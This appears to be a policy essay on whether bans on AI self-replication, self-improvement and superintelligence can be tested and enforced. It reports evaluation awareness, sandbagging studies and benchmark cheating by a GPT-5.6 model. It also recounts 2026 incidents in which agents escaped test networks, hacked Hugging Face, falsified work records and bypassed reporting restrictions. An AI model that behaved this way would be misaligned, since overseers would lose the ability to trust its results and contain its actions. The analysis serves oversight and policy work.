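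The threshold also requires comparing progress with how fast it would have been without the AI, which nobody can observe. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noted from its own research that people answer such surveys inaccurately. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* limits its verdict to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it does not cover the September finding on Opus 5.5.

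Anthropic has since started to measure how it divides the work between people and AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI does none of the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its work using internal records, including Slack messages, and found that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

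The index comes closer than most measures to what the bans on self-improvement describe, because both depend on how much people direct the work. On a strict reading, a ban on self-improvement without human approval or help covers only AL5, and Anthropic is nowhere near breaching it. But at AL4, one person may supervise 30 tasks at once and approve most of them without a close look. The records might show that someone approved the work, but not how carefully.

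A rising share of AI-led work also doesn't mean that research is speeding up by the same proportion. Anthropic could be giving Claude its easiest tasks, or ones nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, which calls their independence into question. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that the company believes other laboratories could reproduce the index and have third parties validate it. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described a plan to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. The 26% is so far the company's estimate of its own work, but such evaluators could check the ratings against the original records.

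METR's time horizon is a measure of the model itself, and METR has no model of its own to promote. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and works out how long each takes a skilled person, usually by timing people who do it. It then runs a model on each task repeatedly and records how often it succeeds. Models do worse on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task of length *t* is

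1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half. If β is 1, a model with a time horizon of eight hours would complete a two-hour task 80% of the time.

A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take a human, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes. It also fails half of all eight-hour tasks, so the horizon is a poor measure of how long anyone can safely leave the model alone. Uuk and colleagues marked METR's 2025 paper on time horizons "proceed with caution" on all three of their criteria, noting that success at programming does not establish the ability to act autonomously in very different fields. This is less of a problem for a ban on self-improvement than for other bans, because much AI research is programming.

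For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Four brought up task length as a key measure of progress towards automated AI research, and described a path from tasks of one or two hours to projects of 40 hours or more. Completing such a project might be a reasonable warning sign. But completing a long project on a test is different from choosing which projects are worth doing, and no task length marks the point at which a model starts improving itself. In May 2026 METR said that its current tasks could not reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, which are the lengths that matter most for a ban. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours.

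The interviews also show how much the answer depends on the definition. Field and colleagues asked about AI systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models, which arguably covers any good programming assistant. They contrast this with an earlier definition that requires a system able to replace any remote research worker at a leading company. The interviewees were split on whether regulatory red lines were a good idea, though 20 of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on release, half expected companies to keep such models for internal use. If so, outside testers might never get access to the models that a ban on self-improvement was meant to cover.

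### Superintelligence

There is no accepted test for superintelligence, whether a law defines it by comparison with people, as the US sponsors do, or by the threat it poses to the authorities, as the British draft does. There are many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring method), but each covers a small part of what people can do.

FrontierMath shows how quickly a benchmark can become too easy. Epoch AI built it from original mathematics problems, and its hardest section, Tier 4, is meant to challenge professional researchers. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch had by then corrected errors in many of the problems and reduced the set to 43, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but corrections can't account for most of a gap that size. Astra later solved the one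 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey, describes evaluations in other fields that were supposed to remain difficult for years but became saturated within months. A saturated benchmark sets only a lower limit on what a model can do, while enforcing a ban on superintelligence requires knowing how far the model's ability extends beyond the test. Two models could both score 98% in mathematics even if one were slightly better than a good professor and the other far better than any living mathematician.

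Harder problems would help for a while. But as models get better, fewer people can write problems that are hard enough or check the answers, although in mathematics software can verify some proofs. Contests between models avoid saturation because they have no maximum score. In the Arena ranking, which Stanford HAI also reports, people vote for the better of two models' answers, and the organisers convert the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 four companies were within 25 points of one another, and under the usual formula a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of the time. The ratings can show which models people prefer, but no humans compete, so they can't show whether any model exceeds human performance.

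Whether a model appears to surpass experts can depend on the test. The UK AI Security Institute wrote several hundred questions on biology and chemistry and had people with doctorates or equivalent experience answer them. The experts got 38% right in biology, and by 2025 the best model got about 60% right. But models had trouble completing a biological design task from start to finish, because they failed to put the pieces together in the right order.

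When a prohibited capability is defined as the ability to overpower governments, evaluators can at least test some of the skills involved. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* includes tests of computer security knowledge and checks whether the attack code a model writes works. These tests are useful measures of hacking skill, but they don't show whether the model could sustain an attack against people fighting back.

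Uuk and colleagues looked for evidence about loss of control more broadly, including persuasion, deception and self-preservation. Three of them independently graded 19 studies and gave none a high mark for how well its results would apply in the real world. They suspect that no responsible researcher could earn a high mark for testing the most dangerous abilities, because a realistic enough test would itself be dangerous. The absence of strong evidence therefore gives little reassurance that a model lacks these abilities.

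### Which ban has a testable trigger now?

Only the ban on autonomous replication has a trigger that officials could test today. They could specify a set of machines and their defences, have a model try to copy itself from one machine to another without help, and set a success rate that counts as a breach. A developer could run the same test and usually get the same result.

The hard part of testing whether a model can copy itself is choosing which defences it must get past. On the undefended machines that Palisade used, Qwen3.6-27B already copies itself in a third of runs, and anyone can download it. A ban based on that test would make everyone who has the file an offender, and there is no realistic way to collect all the copies. If the test required a model to get past a monitored corporate network and survive for a month, existing models might well be legal, but nobody has published such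 a trial. Legislators would have to decide which test matches the danger they have in mind. I expect most of them to choose a harder test than Palisade's, since it is difficult to treat an ability as a catastrophe in itself when it has been available on the internet for months without a known outbreak.

A ban on self-improvement could have a trigger only if it applied to companies. An inspector with access to a developer's records could check how much research AI carried out without human direction, and could set a limit on it. The British draft's offence of pursuing automated AI research already works roughly like this. The limit would require inspectors inside the company, because outsiders cannot see who approved what. It would also have to close the draft's loophole for perfunctory approval. A court could not use Anthropic's index or METR's time horizon to establish that a particular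 set of weights was illegal.

For superintelligence, a government would have to write the ban around something else it can measure, such as hacking skill or training compute.

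## Can a clean test result be trusted?

Even if officials agree on a test, such as whether a model can copy itself to another machine, a clean result shows only that the model failed under the conditions the testers chose. A single success would show that it has the ability. CFG makes the same point about lying. One lie in a hundred tests is strong evidence that a model can lie, but a hundred honest answers show only that it didn't lie in those situations. Partly for this reason, the UK AI Security Institute has declined to designate any system as safe.

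Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say a model has an ability if it performs well on some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a prompt can ask the model to act as a professional translator but can't include a French-English dictionary. A tester can prove that an ability is present with one such prompt, but can prove it absent only by ruling out all of them. A capability ban widens the search further, because it also covers what the model could do after fine-tuning and with better tools.

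Evaluators can sometimes prove from a model's design that it lacks a capability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that cannot process audio because it wasn't designed to. No comparable proof exists that a model lacks skill at research or hacking.

A clean result is still evidence, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Let *p* be the chance, before the test, that the model has the capability, and *d* the chance that the test would reveal it. If the test never gives a false alarm, the chance that the model has the capability despite a clean result is

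*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

If a model has a 10% chance of having the prohibited capability, and a test would detect that capability 80% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. If the initial chance is 50%, the same result leaves it at about 17%. So a clean result becomes less reassuring as models improve and are more likely to have the capability, even if the test stays equally good. In practice nobody knows the detection rate, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do.

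### Weak elicitation

In the CyberSecEval 2 test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. After Project Naptime gave it better scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). If a law had banned models that could exploit more than half of these flaws, GPT-4 Turbo would have passed the first test even though it was illegal.

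Small differences in a prompt can hide a model's ability. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Safety training can also make test results misleading, because methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge often only hide it, and users keep finding prompts that bring it back. A model can also pick up a missing skill from material in its prompt, so one that narrowly fails every part of a task might complete the whole task if given the right documents.

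Under-elicitation matters less when the worry is human misuse, because evaluators only need to be better than criminals at getting a model to do dangerous work. But bans on self-replication and superintelligence concern what a system could do on its own, and it might use its abilities better than any evaluator can.

Barnett and Thiergart of MIRI, the group behind the draft treaty, conclude that under current methods no amount of extra testing can set an upper limit on a model's abilities. The GPT-4 Turbo case supports the narrower claim that one set of testers fell very far short of finding what the model could do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that later models may depend less on special scaffolding, which would shrink such gaps, but they consider this very uncertain.

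### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. Anthropic recorded a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic counted only cases in which the model mentioned the test in its written reasoning. Its figures are minimums, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

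Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked 12 models to classify 746 records of AI sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. However, the models were answering a direct question about each record, and a model in the middle of a hacking test may not consider whether it is being tested. The ratings also depended partly on which company's model had written the answers in a record, a bias that Li and colleagues could reduce but not eliminate.

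A model that recognises a test makes the result unreliable only if it then behaves differently. OpenAI warned in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that models' awareness of being evaluated can shift results in either direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the evidence, a study of six models by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

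The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, and the study measured how models behave, not what they can do. It gives no direct evidence that capability tests underestimate models, but it shows that testers can't assume they know which way a model's awareness of being tested will bias a result.

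Testers can make tests more realistic, but newer models may recognize tests that older ones did not. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) because the model wrote about being tested too often for the results to be reliable. A court or regulator in the same position would still have to reach a decision.

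### Models that underperform on purpose

Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging. A developer might arrange it, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions, and a ban with prison sentences would give developers a strong motive. A model might also sandbag without being told to. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report allows for both possibilities and suggests that a model could hold back to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

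*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators would notice models sandbagging, meaning deliberately underperforming on tests. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which ones, without training the models further. It classified one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that were not sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, while tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

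The first team was trying to win, and it planted odd habits in the honest models to cause false alarms. It also trained the sandbaggers directly to underperform, which resembles cheating by a developer more than a model underperforming on its own. All the sandbaggers came from one base model, so the game's results can't be used as a general detection rate.

The evidence that models sandbag spontaneously is much weaker. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 UK AI Security Institute report, which found that many studies of whether models secretly pursue their own aims relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated interpretations. A regulator would be right to guard against spontaneous sandbagging, but on present evidence, weak elicitation is a more likely reason for a missed capability.

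### Tests that run out of hard tasks

When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the tasks were close to saturation. The model also cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffolding. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

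The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly, and scoring it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Excluding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

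METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This was sensible, but a regulator could not have reached the same conclusion from the time horizon alone. If a law had banned models with a horizon above 40 hours, Sol would have been legal by METR's usual method and illegal by the other two.

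The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported that all five leading models in a set of UK AI Security Institute hacking tests took forbidden shortcuts, and that most did not admit it when asked. Better-guarded tests would help with the cheating. Longer tasks would help where tests are too easy, but they are expensive. To find out that a task takes a skilled person a month, testers have to pay someone for a month.

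### Fine-tuning the model before testing it

The best-supported way to reveal a hidden ability is to train the model briefly on the task and then test it. Greenblatt and colleagues tried this on models they had trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password. On tasks that needed long answers, such as programming, training on one good example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Examples that were often wrong never recovered the full ability, however many the team used. When the team could recognise a good answer but not write one, reinforcement learning usually still worked, as long as the model had passable examples to start from.

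In Taylor and colleagues' game, training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also raised the scores of some models that weren't sandbagging, so it was a poor way to identify the ones that were. That matters much less for a capability ban, because the ban would depend on what a model can do after competent tuning, whether or not it had been sandbagging.

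Fine-tuning should work well for autonomous replication, since engineers can write a correct example of copying a model to a new machine. It should work worst for superintelligence, because nobody can write examples of work that no human can do. Barnett and Thiergart raise this objection, and Greenblatt and colleagues accept it as a limit of their method. In both experiments, the researchers had also hidden the abilities themselves, which may make them easier to recover than abilities hidden in other ways.

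A long enough training run during a test teaches a model new skills instead of revealing existing ones, so a law would have to limit how much tuning a test allows. It would also have to define "easily" if it used the US sponsors' earlier wording.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have less reason than a developer to stop once a test comes back clean. For its evaluation of Sol, METR received the final model, a version without its usual guardrails, the model's unedited reasoning, and information about incidents inside OpenAI. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR understood that review as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions. It still advised readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended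 on private information.

In November 2026 Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a plan for staff of Transluce, a research group, to work inside OpenAI for six weeks. They would review the company's alignment tests, which concern deception and similar behaviour, but not its tests of hacking or research skill. Companies still do most testing themselves, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. It is easier to believe that an independent tester tried hard, but METR was independent and still could not get a robust figure for Sol.

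### Treating "cannot rule out" as a finding

A developer can also act before it has proof that a model has a dangerous capability. OpenAI tightened security around Astra because it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and concluded 25 days later that the model met the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic had similarly released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons.

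In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It released the first model it treated as High about two months later, so its planning came before the capability was established.

This approach removes much of the delay between a model having a capability and someone proving it, but it produces false alarms. These become more common as tests run out of hard tasks, because more models then fall into the range where nobody can rule the capability out. On a strict reading, METR's interval of 13 to 11,400 hours would have put Sol in that range for almost any threshold, and only METR's wider judgement kept it out. Someone has to decide how much remaining doubt is enough to raise an alarm. A mistaken alarm did OpenAI little harm when the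 consequence was a few weeks of tighter security, but it would do an executive far more harm if the consequence were prison.

### Who has to prove it

In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. If the offence is possessing a model with a banned capability, an expert's testimony that she "cannot rule out" the capability leaves reasonable doubt, and the court should acquit. The 17% chance that the model has the capability in the earlier example is far too low to convict. Weaknesses in the tests therefore help the defendant, so a developer has reason to test lightly and keep the clean result for its defence.

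Prosecutors can still use doubt about a test result as evidence of recklessness. If a developer wrote that it could not rule out a capability and continued anyway, that record is good evidence that it knew of the risk. The British draft's offence of reckless development works on that basis. In the United States, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office says the Act would also punish attempts to violate the ban. It threatens companies with a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. An attempt ordinarily requires intent, so prosecutors would look mostly at plans and internal messages and much less at test scores. These offences cover developers who are reckless or who intend to break the ban, but neither settles whether a particular model is legal.

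Under a permit system the developer has to show that the capability is absent, so the regulator would refuse a permit on the same 17%. The developer still has a motive to test gently because it wants a clean result, but the regulator can reject a result from a weak test and demand another. A developer that hasn't looked for the capability has nothing to submit, so it can no longer use ignorance as a defence.

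Taken literally, a requirement to prove that a model lacks a prohibited capability would block almost every model, because such proof is hardly ever possible. Regulators would have to accept a margin of safety instead. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that a developer who claims its model is unable to cause a catastrophe must show a large margin, because better scaffolding may later make the model more dangerous. GPT-2 has such a margin. But by the time AI systems can automate half of all cognitive tasks, they would probably have some dangerous abilities, such as replicating profitably on the internet. Regulators would therefore approve small models easily and refuse leading ones more and more often, including some that are harmless. Supporters of a ban would mostly welcome that, but developers could fairly object that they were being punished for the limits of the tests.

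The two burdens of proof can coexist if they carry different penalties. A regulator could order a developer to secure a model or stop training it when tests cannot rule out the prohibited capability, while prison would require proof of intent or recklessness. The British draft comes close to this, since it lets the home secretary suspend work long before any trial.

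## Is discovery after training too late?

A government that learns of a prohibited model a month after training ended is too late to prevent the breach, but it may still be able to prevent harm. The model's existence does no harm by itself, because stored weights do nothing until the developer, or someone else who gets a copy, runs them.

Whether the discovery comes early enough depends on how long three things take. Let *D* be the detection time, from the moment the model first has the capability until someone with the power to act understands that it does. Let *R* be the response time, from then until the model can no longer do damage. Let *H* be the time from the moment the model first has the capability until the harm becomes irreversible. A government that finds the breach late can still prevent the harm if

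*D* + *R* < *H*.

*H* ends at the last moment when a response would still work, which may be long before anyone is hurt. If thieves copy a model in March and use it to attack a power grid in June, *H* ended in March, because locking up the developer's own copy in April would not stop the attack.

Nobody knows *H* in advance, so officials have to reason with probabilities. Suppose a prohibited model has a 1% chance each week of being stolen or causing an irreversible accident. The chance that neither happens during a delay of *n* weeks is then 0.99ⁿ, or about 94% for six weeks and 77% for six months. On these assumptions, the risk from late discovery grows with the delay, and a government could reasonably spend money to shorten the delay.

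A dangerous model creates a problem for governments even before it causes an accident. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, according to *The Closing Window*, but running it takes only a few. So once a copy may have leaked, a government has to worry about every small cluster as well as the few very large data centres where training happens. Peter Barnett of MIRI, who wrote the paper, concludes that it would be far cheaper never to train such a model. That is a good argument for prevention, but late discovery is still useful while one developer holds all the copies, because officials can concentrate on that developer's computers. Barnett treats this as the minimum response, but worries that the weights may have leaked before the monitoring began.

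### The nuclear inspectors' deadline

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civil nuclear material into weapons, and it plans its inspections around a similar comparison. The 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary defines conversion time as the time a country would need to turn a material into the metal parts of a bomb. Detection time is the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, and it should roughly match conversion time. The IAEA then sets a detection goal for each kind of material.

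| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxides and other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA bases its conversion times on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that the country already has the necessary factories, has tested its processes on dummy parts, and has built everything in the bomb except the nuclear core. If it has concluded that a country has no undeclared material or activities, it may allow itself more time.

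Even so, the goals are looser than *D* + *R* < *H* would require. A country that diverted plutonium metal could finish the parts about three weeks before the one-month deadline. Where the detection deadline matches the conversion time, inspectors would learn of the diversion at about the moment the parts were ready, leaving little time to respond beyond what transport and final assembly take. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) described a broad range of opinion on how fast detection needs to be, and on whether to spend effort on faster detection or on a better chance of detecting anything at all. In the 2022 edition the IAEA kept the conversion times but defined detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step towards a bomb, which is closer to *H*.

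AI regulators could use the nuclear inspectors' method, which is to estimate the shortest time to harm and work back to how often to inspect. They could also make a similarly pessimistic assumption, that whoever gets hold of the weights already has the chips and software to run them. But they would need their own time estimates. Engineers can estimate how long it takes to cast plutonium, but nobody has a comparable figure for the time between a model gaining a capability and a disaster. Nuclear inspectors also look for material missing from a declared stock, which wouldn't reveal the theft of a model, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. A finished model also needs no conversion before it can be used.

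### Locking up, deleting and withholding a model

Until a copy of the weights gets out, the developer can isolate them, stop running the model and decline to release it. OpenAI's handling of its July break-in, described below, gives a rough idea of how long that takes. The company reported that, after an alert on 19 July, it had shut down every use of the model family responsible and locked down the weights by 23 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family. It therefore took OpenAI ten days to find the last known copy in use, even with a strong reason to hurry and full access to its own machines.

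Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out the best-known policy built on this kind of control in 2024. Under an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, certain safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay release or stop development if they aren't. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has this form. Agreeing on the response beforehand should shorten *R*, because nobody has to invent it in a crisis. But the commitment protects people only if stopping at the threshold is still early enough, which requires *D* + *R* to be less than *H*. Unlike a ban, it lets the developer keep a model that crosses the threshold, behind stronger safeguards. Under a ban, a developer with the same model and test result would have committed an offence, and would have less reason to report the result.

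The natural remedy under a ban is to delete the model, and the US bill would have its new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If an honest developer deletes every copy, nobody can later steal or misuse them. Outsiders such as rival governments have much less reason to be reassured, because they still can't verify a deletion, and Barnett points out that a developer could secretly extract a copy much more easily than a thief could. Even tamper-proof records of the training run wouldn't prove that every copy was gone.

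Deleting the model also leaves the developer with the training code, the data and the staff who know what worked, so it can repeat the run. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A run that took 90 days would take 30 days on the same chips a year later at the low end of that range, and a day and a half at the high end. Anything the model has already contributed to other models also remains after deletion, which is why OpenAI stopped work on the derived models as well.

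Deletion therefore delays the developer by at most the length of one training run. It also helps a ban. The developer could say it didn't know what the first run's model would be able to do, but it would know if it ran the same recipe again, so a law could forbid the repeat without that uncertainty.

### What happened in 2026

The main objection to this argument is that harm can occur while the developer is still training or testing the model, as it did several times in 2026.

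The best-documented incident is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its technical report, OpenAI traced the behaviour to May, when agents (models working through tasks with tools) in its training runs began leaving messages for one another on an internal server provided for installing software. By 26 May, some had reached the internet without permission, and a team at OpenAI had noticed some cases. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and advised that the run didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked the server out. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

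Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July, a week after it ended and 23 days after the June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the company as having missed or failed to act on several signs. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm in June, but the leaders responsible for incidents didn't understand what the messages between agents meant. *D* therefore has to run until somebody understands the evidence.

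OpenAI invited two staff members of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them. The attack subsided after many agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR doesn't know why they ended then, and nobody at OpenAI yet knew about the attack.

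The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied for much of the reading on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident, so the dates of its response come from the company itself. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but it is easier to design monitoring for an attack that has already happened.

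The damage was mostly repairable. Hugging Face had already replaced some of the stolen credentials by the time OpenAI called, and OpenAI rebuilt the affected part of its own systems. If the agents had been trying to do something permanent, the same delay would have been far too long. Withholding the model from the public made no difference, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

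The case also shows a conflict in capability testing. OpenAI ran the models without its usual safeguards to measure their full ability, as good elicitation requires. Better elicitation shortens *D* because testers are less likely to miss a capability. But it can also shorten *H*, because the most thorough test of a dangerous skill is also one of the most dangerous ways to run the model.

Detection may also get harder. Agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would check those records. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. Human investigators use the same records. Writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot, and perhaps the last. A repairable accident helps regulators detect problems early only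 if the evidence it leaves is accurate.

Other companies had similar trouble. Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by third parties and got unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. A Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in a test's configuration gave it internet access. Outside evaluators can make a clean test result more credible, as METR's work does, but somebody has to secure every additional place where a model runs.

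On 20 September an OpenAI model reached the live internet during training. An agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). In its safety case, the argument that the run was acceptably safe, OpenAI had wrongly assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, but was right that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

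In July, 11 days passed between the agents' new route to the internet and the alert that led to their discovery. In September, detection took OpenAI minutes, and most of the delay was in the response. This is progress, and it suggests that *D* can be very short for behaviour that sets off an alarm, but an ability the model hasn't yet used won't set one off. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI's wider review of its models' activity has also led it to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, which suggests that a good deal went unnoticed at the time.

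Internal use can also do less visible harm. IT Brief, a technology news site, described an unreleased OpenAI model that had been told to report its results only on the company's internal chat. It spent about an hour looking for a way around the restrictions, then posted the work to a public code repository. Earlier models had given up when they met the restrictions. The published work was an improvement to a training method. Its release did no obvious damage, but a company can't make a method secret again once outsiders have read it.

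### Theft, open release and the temptation to carry on

When a developer publishes a model's weights, *H* ends with the first downloads by people it can't trace. All testing has to happen before then, though testing methods keep improving afterwards. When better scaffolding revealed far more hacking skill in GPT-4 Turbo than its first test had found, OpenAI still held the weights and could have restricted the model. The developer of an open model would have no way to respond to a similar discovery after release.

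Theft has the same effect and is harder to notice. A regulator may know the date of an open release but may never learn the date of a theft, so it can't be sure that *H* hasn't already ended. If the thieves are few and identifiable, police might still recover the weights, although Barnett doubts that anyone could verify that no other copies exist.

Commercial pressure lengthens both *D* and *R*. A model with a prohibited capability is likely to be unusually useful, and its developer has already paid for the training run when the test results arrive. Barnett expects the temptation to be strongest with models that can automate AI research, because their danger is less obvious than that of a model that can attack a city's power supply. Senator Sanders's office has argued that companies promise to pause when their models outrun their safeguards but have taken no meaningful steps to do so. That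 was too strong even in September, because on 25 July OpenAI had stopped training the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. It also paused training of its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident, resuming on 1 October. But OpenAI decided when each pause began and when the models were safe enough to continue, while competing with companies that hadn't paused.

### A timeline with assumed numbers

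Suppose a model gains a prohibited capability on day 0, at a checkpoint late in training. The developer tests its models every four weeks and needs a week to run and interpret the tests. In the worst case, the capability appears just after a test, so the next test starts on day 28 and the result arrives on day 35. If finding and locking up every copy then takes ten days, as it did at OpenAI in July, *D* + *R* is 45 days.

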